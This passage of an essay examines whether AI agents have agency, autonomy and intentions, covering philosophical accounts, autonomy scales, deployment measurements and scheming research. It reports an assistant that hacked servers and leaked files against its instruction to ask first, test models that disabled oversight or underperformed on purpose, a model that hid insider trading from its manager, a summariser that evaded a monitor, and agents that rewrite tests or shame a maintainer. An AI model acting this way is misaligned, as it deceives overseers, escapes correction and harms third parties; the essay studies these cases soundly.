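The choice of what to measure matters even more. Any fully predictable program is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A score for Alice's assistant would have to be based on something beyond its text, such as whether she got into the class.

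### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every such test depends on earlier choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four, and argue that each requires the observer to make a choice.

- *A boundary.* A person using a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.
- *Being the source of one's actions.* In a causal model, this can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
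- *A goal.* Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- *Adaptation.* An observer can count any change in output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces the output. The swapped heating commands raised exactly this problem.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame and describe the choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but this doesn't make her speed arbitrary. Similarly, once we say what counts as the thermostat and what counts as adaptation, anyone can rewire a heater and check whether the thermostat adapts. Agency would then be relative to a frame, but people could still be right or wrong about it.

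There is often a reason to prefer one frame to another, so the choice need not be arbitrary. Someone deciding whether to shut down Alice's assistant tonight needs to know how the running agent will respond, while someone trying to prevent the next break-in may need to look at the training process. The comparison with physics is limited, however, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically and leave open how to choose one. Interested parties could exploit this. After an accident, a provider might draw the boundary around the assistant and say that the assistant acted, while the developer might draw it around the weights and say that the company supplied only a mathematical function.

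The argument about goals relies on the fact that many goals fit the same behaviour. A realist about mental states can also reply that a goal is an internal state, so this fact shows only that behaviour is not enough to identify it.

### Practical scales

People who write rules for AI agents need a workable way to assess them before these disputes are settled. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four dimensions, without requiring them to have humanlike mental states. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, graded on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* depends on how much a system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical things. *Goal complexity* rises from a single goal pursued directly, through many subgoals that must be balanced, to goals that the system generates itself. *Generality*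 is the range of tasks and domains the system can handle. Together the four grades form a profile, which can change greatly when someone gives the same model new tools.

Alice's assistant shows a weakness in the efficacy scale. It changed Z's servers without a person in between, but it didn't handle physical objects, so neither the human-mediated nor the physical category fits. Rating it as human-mediated would understate the danger, because nobody can make leaked documents secret again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do say the scale is only a starting point.

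Others grade "agenticness", as Bent does. A 2023 OpenAI paper by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues describes agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, though nobody specified their behaviour in advance. Consistency, duration and freedom from advance specification all come in degrees, so a system could become more agentic by working for longer, with no change in its model.

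### Measuring language models

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

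In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. It can measure each block as often as it likes. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors on that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as well during the building task. For example, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers averaged 16 cm, and full use of its skill would give 17 cm, the score would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

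They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four or five). Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only somewhat. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

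Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internal activity. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times on each. It made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers could decode a rough map of where the model was and where the goal was from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map.

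This is closer to the evidence a realist wants, although being able to decode a map doesn't prove that the map caused the moves. The experiment also didn't swap the effects of the commands, as Kenton and colleagues' test would require. Reflecting a grid changes the route, but "left" still moves the model left.

Even a high score on all these measures wouldn't show that the goal was the system's own, since the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Nor would a high score guarantee that the system would behave the same way in other settings. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other internal goals could behave as its makers want as long as doing so served those goals.

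A high goal-directedness score isn't necessarily good, either. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify every means. If an evaluator scored Alice's assistant only on whether it got her into the class, breaking into Z's servers would count as fuller use of its abilities than waiting for her to wake up.

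## What does it mean to call an AI system autonomous?

If Alice's assistant had waited until morning, engineers would have called it less autonomous that night, because it would have depended on her for its next step. A philosopher might see no difference in its autonomy, since it would have been pursuing her goal either way.

Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, or working without human involvement, while philosophers usually use it to mean self-government. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other, which suggests that the two are largely independent. A monk who has freely vowed obedience may let his abbot decide how he spends every hour, but he may still govern himself as fully as anyone as long as he stands by the vow. Formosa and colleagues, however, put both kinds of autonomy on one spectrum. A driverless car that picks its own route is near the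 bottom, above a remote-controlled car, and mature humans are at the top. This suggests that a system moves towards self-government as it needs less supervision.

### Giving oneself a law

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), calls a will autonomous when it acts on a law that it gives itself. Someone who avoids lying only to protect his reputation is not autonomous in this sense, because he takes his rule from something he happens to want. Kant calls this heteronomy, or being ruled from outside, even though the want is his own. An autonomous person refuses to lie even when lying would do him no harm.

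The law has to be one that everyone could act on. Kant imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises or lend money because of them. The man can work this out without anyone's command, so Kant thinks the law against false promises comes from the man's own reason.

To follow Alice's rule in this way, her assistant would have to understand why one should consult people before taking serious steps on their behalf, and ask first for that reason. Good behaviour wouldn't prove that it did. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business, and so acts just as an honest shopkeeper would.

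A Kantian might doubt that the assistant is autonomous because it may produce text that states reasons without being able to recognise anything as a reason. This is a stronger reason for doubt than the assistant's training or the fact that causes determine what software does, neither of which is enough to rule out autonomy. Parents also teach children honesty with praise and punishment. Kant believed that human actions, seen as events in nature, have causes that determine them too, and he located freedom outside the natural order.

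### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) gives an account of free will that doesn't depend on a moral law. On this account, people have free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop taking it. One wants the desire to stop to win, and feels helpless when it loses. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire wins. The unwilling addict lacks free will but, unlike the wanton, has a view about his own desires.

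An engineer could build software with a similar structure. Suppose a coding agent tends to make a failing test pass by writing code that works only for that test. A second process inspects each plan and rejects such shortcuts, so it controls which of the agent's tendencies takes effect. This would match Frankfurt's account only if the system wanted something, which realists about mental states may deny. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that even in people, a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the person really wants. A similar objection applies to the inspecting process, which is one more program that the developer installed.

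Formosa and colleagues therefore ask for more than Frankfurt does. The values a person acts on must not result from manipulation or oppression, and the person must be able to reflect on them and change them. Attitudes such as self-respect also matter, and a model can write "I respect myself" without having self-respect. Formosa and colleagues also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in requiring a range of worthwhile options. Raz's example of someone who lacks them is a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

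An agent with access to a whole computer has more options than the man in the pit, but it is much harder to see how it could revise its own ends. An agent can already write a criticism of its instructions, and may even act on that criticism during a task. This would be self-government only if the criticism came from standards that the system holds steadily and can itself re-examine, rather than from whatever text is in its input. An assistant that could revise its ends might decide that Alice would be better off without the class, so few customers would want to buy one.

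### Ten levels, then six

Engineers' scales set ends aside and grade how people and machines divide up the work. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels are roughly these:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
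3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
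9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, and only the reporting changes. The scale therefore combines how much the computer decides for itself with how much it tells people. A modern agent that acts without approval but logs every step would be at level 7, although it may decide as much for itself as an agent at level 9.

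SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At level 0, a person does all the driving. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no one ready to take over, but it still drives itself only in limited conditions, such as on certain streets. A level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. Levels 4 and 5 therefore differ in where the car can drive, not in how much help it needs while driving. SAE advises against calling any of these cars "autonomous", partly because the word means self-government in law, and even the most advanced cars follow algorithms and their users' commands.

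Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the six levels of driving automation to AI systems in general. A grammar checker that only suggests corrections is at level 1. Level 5 includes a farming system that decides when to plant, irrigate and harvest, and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight. But Mirsky assumes that every system above level 0 keeps to a "persistent mission", so disobedience at level 5 would mean rejecting the whole mission. The farming system does not decide whether to farm, so a system can reach the top of this scale without any self-government.

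### Grading by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities. To show this, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only how the agent handles a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

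| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they share out the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but can't take over. |
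| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" broadly means whatever prompts an action. In one of their examples, an agent can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy.

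These two agents differ in something close to what IMDA calls an action-space. Someone who thinks agency requires beliefs and desires wouldn't agree that a program gains agency when a developer gives it a web browser. The examples still show that a developer can limit an agent by taking away tools or by making it ask first. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

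### Freedom from control and the ability to cope

In "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and three co-authors argue that any single scale of autonomy is misleading, because the word covers at least two different properties: *self-directedness*, which is freedom from outside control, and *self-sufficiency*, which is the ability to manage without outside help. A new employee left alone in a shop has a lot of self-directedness but may have little self-sufficiency. An experienced surgeon who needs a colleague's signature before every operation has a lot of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness.

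A company that wants to make its agent "more autonomous" could either remove approval steps or improve the agent's skills. If it removes approval steps from an agent that can't cope alone, the agent will make mistakes that nobody is there to catch. Improving the agent's skills but keeping every approval step may waste people's time.

Both properties also vary with the task and the setting. Bradshaw and his co-authors point out that no person or machine is competent at everything, and that even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* adopts their view, though its experiments vary only self-directedness.

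Feng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by separating autonomy from capability, so their levels mostly reflect how self-directed an agent is. But their proposed test partly undoes this separation. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user, then adds more help in each round until the agent succeeds at enough tasks. The least help with which it succeeds determines its level. Suppose an agent can do every task alone, but its designers built it to consult the user whenever one is available. It would pass the first round, and the evaluator would put it at level 5, because the test measures how much help the agent needs rather than how much its designers make it ask for.

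A hospital could use one agent, with the same model and tools, both to rebook missed appointments and to adjust the doses of patients' medicines. If nobody approves its actions in either job, and staff can only watch and switch it off, both deployments are at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

The agent is much more self-sufficient at booking appointments than at choosing doses. It can check the calendar to see whether an appointment is free, but a patient with a rare disease may need a judgement that it can't make reliably. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, think that fully independent workflows will be inappropriate in many healthcare settings, and give rare diseases as one reason. If the hospital requires a doctor to approve each new dose, the agent becomes less self-directed in that job, whether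 or not the approval amounts to real control. Its ability to choose doses stays the same. How autonomous the agent is therefore depends on which job is meant, and on whether autonomy means self-sufficiency or self-directedness.

### What the law means by the word

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act's introductory recitals explain this as some independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention. The definition helps to decide which systems the Act covers, so it works as a threshold rather than a scale, and the Act doesn't set out what the levels are. A spam filter that sorts messages without asking anyone meets this part of the definition, and so does Alice's assistant. An automatic door might meet it too, but another part of the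 definition excludes the door by requiring a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

IMDA uses the word "autonomous" to identify where existing liability rules may be hard to apply. It considers whether a system can define the steps of its work, and whether people approve those steps or only the result. A payroll program that follows a fixed script without approval is autonomous in the second respect but not the first. IMDA is concerned that when people intervene less, accountability may become harder to assign, and the system is more likely to do something unexpected.

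IMDA measures autonomy by how much humans intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues measure it by how much users do, and they allow a user to be another AI agent. Neither definition requires self-government. An agent that needs another agent's approval for every step has little autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it may have a great deal by IMDA's if no person intervenes. IMDA's definition is more useful to a court looking for a human decision behind some harm, and Feng and colleagues' is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether anything checks the agent's work.

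### Permission, practice and capability

Alice's assistant was able to break into a server. It had been instructed to ask first, but it didn't. Its capability, the autonomy Alice had granted it and the autonomy it exercised were three different things. A definition based on how developers *design* an agent to operate fits this case awkwardly, because if Y had designed the assistant to work with Alice as an approver, it would still count as a level 4 agent even when it treated her as an observer.

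Anthropic, which sells AI agents, has published some of the best evidence on how much autonomy they exercise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, up to early 2026. Some of these interactions took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and the rest came from customers who build products on the models.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests this is because experienced users no longer check every step and instead watch for trouble, though it acknowledges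 that they may also be attempting harder tasks.

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so the model's own behaviour also limited how much autonomy it exercised.

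Anthropic compares this with an estimate of capability by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because it measures how long a person would need rather than how long the model runs. It still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

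Short turns are weak evidence for this conclusion. Many tasks are small, and a faster model finishes the same task in a shorter turn without being less autonomous. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures show that people could intervene less without getting worse results, but not how much further they could have reduced their interventions.

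Anthropic made all of these measurements except METR's estimate, and it used Claude for many of the classifications. For example, Claude judged that people were involved in 87% of the actions customers' systems took on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on complex ones. Staff checked a sample and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

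### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the company's own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic found Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

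These two findings are consistent because of how the scale defines its levels. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "Leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5 an AI system would find a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without people.

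In everyday speech, someone who leads a project usually has a say in what it is for, but Claude can "lead" a task, as this scale defines it, without any say in why the company wants it done. The rise since February is also hard to interpret, because a task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4, and by August more than 90% of the work was already at level 3 or above. A modest improvement across many tasks just below level 4 could therefore produce a large jump in the share.

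IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. So the developer made this measurement too, using its own models for both steps. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

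Anthropic also described how it monitors these agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what the agents have already done and passes about 50 cases a week to people. The automated monitor makes the agents less self-directed in Bradshaw's sense, because it controls them from outside, but it doesn't reduce their autonomy as IMDA defines it, because it isn't a person.

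METR, an outside organisation, has since examined the closely related question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information from the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and other researchers can't now weigh those interpretations.

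## Can an AI system intend what it does?

An AI agent that works all night without anyone's approval may still not intend what it does. Philosophers disagree about what would show that it does. Elizabeth Anscombe ties intention to a special kind of knowledge, Donald Davidson to the causes of an action, and Michael Bratman to planning. A program could therefore have intentions on one account and lack them on another.

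### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from the question "Why are you doing that?", meant as a request for the person's reasons. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney (2025) apply this question to a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can answer that he is drawing a robot. The question would not apply if he replied that he hadn't known he was moving it. Following the philosopher John Schwenkler, they turn this into three conditions: the man must know what he is doing, know it without observing himself, and be able to explain why he is doing it, also without observing himself.

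On this account, Alice didn't intend the break-in, because she didn't know it was happening. It is harder to say whether her assistant intended it. Suppose someone asks a coding agent why it changed a file. The model produces an answer from a transcript that includes the change and the text before it, and a different model could read the same transcript and give an equally good answer. The agent's model therefore seems to be explaining the action from observation.

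A plan that an agent writes before it acts differs from the answers it gives when questioned later. Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. A coding agent can use its plan as the man uses his list, by changing the code when it doesn't match the plan. Its later answers are more like the detective's notes.

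Zhang and Varshney wouldn't accept that the plan expresses knowledge. They think AI systems only simulate giving reasons, because the systems lack consciousness and take no part in the communities where people learn what counts as a reason. This would exclude every AI system, however it worked. They also assert that AI systems lack consciousness without arguing for it. Anscombe's conditions may also be too strict for people. Davidson describes someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether he is succeeding. If he is succeeding, he is making ten copies intentionally.

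### Beliefs and desires that cause the act

On Davidson's account, an act is intentional only if a belief and a desire cause it in the right way. There is fairly good evidence that language models have something like beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. The internal board therefore helped cause the moves. Nobody has shown this for the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

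Desire is harder to find. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) look for it in agents that researchers built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file that lists its goals and observations in ordinary English. A program feeds the important entries to a language model, which writes a plan for the day that determines what the agent does. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

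Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that having the desire most plausibly consists in having the right sentence in the file, with these effects on behaviour. Deleting the sentence and running the simulation again would test whether it caused the invitations. But a sceptic could accept that it did and still deny that the agent wanted a party. For example, a note on a fridge can cause someone to buy milk, but the desire for milk belongs to the person who reads it.

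Davidson himself came to see that explaining actions by their causes leaves out intentions that nobody has acted on. For example, someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start.

### Intention as a commitment

Bratman put such plans at the centre of his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone can want both to go out tonight and to stay at home, but once she intends to go out, she treats the matter as settled unless something new comes up. She then has to work out how to get there, rules out conflicting plans, and checks her progress, adjusting if the bus doesn't come. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) recounts how AI researchers adopted this idea of intention in an earlier generation of programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

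Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix invoices that show the wrong date to customers abroad, and the agent writes a plan to store every date in one standard time zone.

This plan raises *problems of means*. The agent has to find every place where the program records a date and decide what to do about old invoices. Current coding agents handle such problems well. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents break a large objective into subgoals, often writing out a list of steps and then following it.

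The plan should also *screen out rival options*. The agent may discover that it can correct one page immediately by adding five hours to the date shown there. The page would be right today but wrong again once the stored dates changed, so this shortcut conflicts with the plan. An agent that can see its plan may well reject the shortcut, but the plan is only one item in the model's input, as Alice's instruction to ask first was. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes went to fetch a key that no longer opened anything, so a model can pursue options that do nothing for its goal.

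Finally, the agent *tracks its success*. It runs tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. If it makes them pass by rewriting them, it was tracking the test results and not the dates. On Bratman's account it would still have an intention, but not the one the user wanted.

These roles also separate what someone intends from side effects. Bratman compares two bomber pilots who both expect to kill children at a school beside a munitions factory. One wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy, and the other wants to destroy the factory. If the children moved away, only the first pilot would have a reason to find out where they had gone. Similarly, if the first attempt on Z's servers had failed, Alice's assistant would probably have looked for another way to get the document. If the strangers' files had stayed private, its plan would have given it no reason to expose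 them.

A coding agent's commitments may not last long. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, though a developer can save plans in a file, as Smallville's designers did. Ferreira notes that most current agents also act only when a request, a schedule or another outside event activates them. A person who intends to phone her mother on Sunday can remember to do it on her own, but an agent with the same plan in a file does nothing until something starts it. This doesn't seem to rule out intention, since people rely on alarms too.

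### When the explanation works

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this test to language models' ability to use new names to refer to new things. They find this ability easier to explain by attributing intentions to a model than by describing how its program works. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have such states.

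Coding agents strengthen the case for attributing intentions to AI systems. Goldstein and Levinstein say it seems natural to credit such an agent with beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan. In Smallville, one agent's goal of holding a party explains its many conversations that day, which would otherwise have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretationist theory implies that agents of this kind have beliefs and desires.

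List (2025) largely follows Dennett in *Can AI systems have free will?*, but expects many people to find this approach "too interpretivist" because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He also holds that a system has free will only if its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. That brings him close to Davidson, who was an interpretationist about belief but still thought that reasons cause actions.

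### Borrowed aims and borrowed characters

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is open, partly because an agent's goals come from a user's prompt. But that is not a good reason to deny that the agent has intentions. An employee whose manager tells her to book a room intends to book it. Whether a goal is one's own matters for self-government, but none of the three accounts of intention requires people to come up with their own goals.

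A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, but if it wanted something, we would expect it to pursue the same thing however someone phrased the request. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess has no interest in the poem that the same model wrote yesterday. This is plausible for a coding agent that keeps to one plan for hours, though its intentions would then end with the session. Another reply is that the model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But then almost any answer could count as an attempt to please somebody.

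A related objection is that a model only plays characters, and an actor who plays a thief does not intend to steal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario. It is then unclear whether the model is trying to make anyone believe something false or is following an instruction to play a liar.

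This objection is weaker when the model has tools. An actor who takes a real wallet from someone in the audience and spends the money has stolen it, whatever part he was playing. A role that organises hours of planning also functions as Bratman says intentions do. But an actor has plans of his own, such as going home after the show, and it isn't clear that a model has anything comparable apart from its characters. What it does in one role may therefore reveal little about what it would do in another.

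*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, and it is easily confused with intention. A model's word "Paris" might refer to Paris because the model's internal states correspond to the world in a suitable way, but that wouldn't show that the model *intends* to refer to Paris.

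### Tests for hidden goals

Covert behaviour could be better evidence of intention, because hiding something usually has a purpose. AI researchers use "scheming" for the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes several tests for it. In one, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then learned that their developers wanted something else, and some disabled an oversight mechanism so that they could continue. In another test, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It got fewer right than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed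 to underperform.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, published a larger study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about a rule against covert actions, and tested them in more than 180 environments. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

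Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, and describe what models do in mental terms when they don't need to. They want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

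Their criticism shows that many tests reveal little about what models tend to do without encouragement. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model intended what it did in a test. A soldier ordered to take a bridge at all costs still intends the methods he chooses. If a model disables its oversight because this helps with its assigned goal, the sabotage is a means to that goal, and Bratman's account would treat it as intended.

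Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. Automated screening and scoring identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose nearly fivefold, from 65 to 319, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

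In the incident with the highest score, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

The 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues count as "scheming-related" need not each involve a hidden plan. The term can cover a single unwanted action done openly, and almost three-quarters of the incidents only just reached the threshold of 5 out of 9. The growth in incidents may also partly reflect more people using agents, which the researchers' comparisons with other posts don't measure. In the matplotlib case, the agent does seem to have looked for a new means after the first had failed. The case would be stronger evidence that the agent intended to get the code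 accepted if the agent had gone back to check whether the post had worked.

### Reflex or plan

To build a deception detector, researchers need examples of models that are definitely deceiving someone and of models that definitely aren't. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to achieve. They borrow a distinction from studies of animals between strategic deception and other ways of misleading. A stick insect misleads predators by how it looks, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. Neither is strategic deception, unlike a poker player's bluff, which she bases on what she expects her opponent to believe.

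One way to test the dog is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit. The same question arises about a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow setting, but say they would need to investigate further to know.

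A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a company has no debts and in another that it has large debts. The model may be lying, or the second prompt may have included a document that changed what it believed. Researchers can vary such details and rerun the conversation thousands of times, which they could never do with a person. They still have to decide which pattern of answers would count as a belief.

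### What the written reasoning can show

A chain of thought sometimes seems to state an intention outright. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip. Before reporting to its manager, it wrote that it couldn't admit using the tip and would have to word its answer to avoid suspicion. The text contains both a purpose and a way to achieve it. It may also have helped to cause the lie the model then told, since a model's next output depends on what it has already written.

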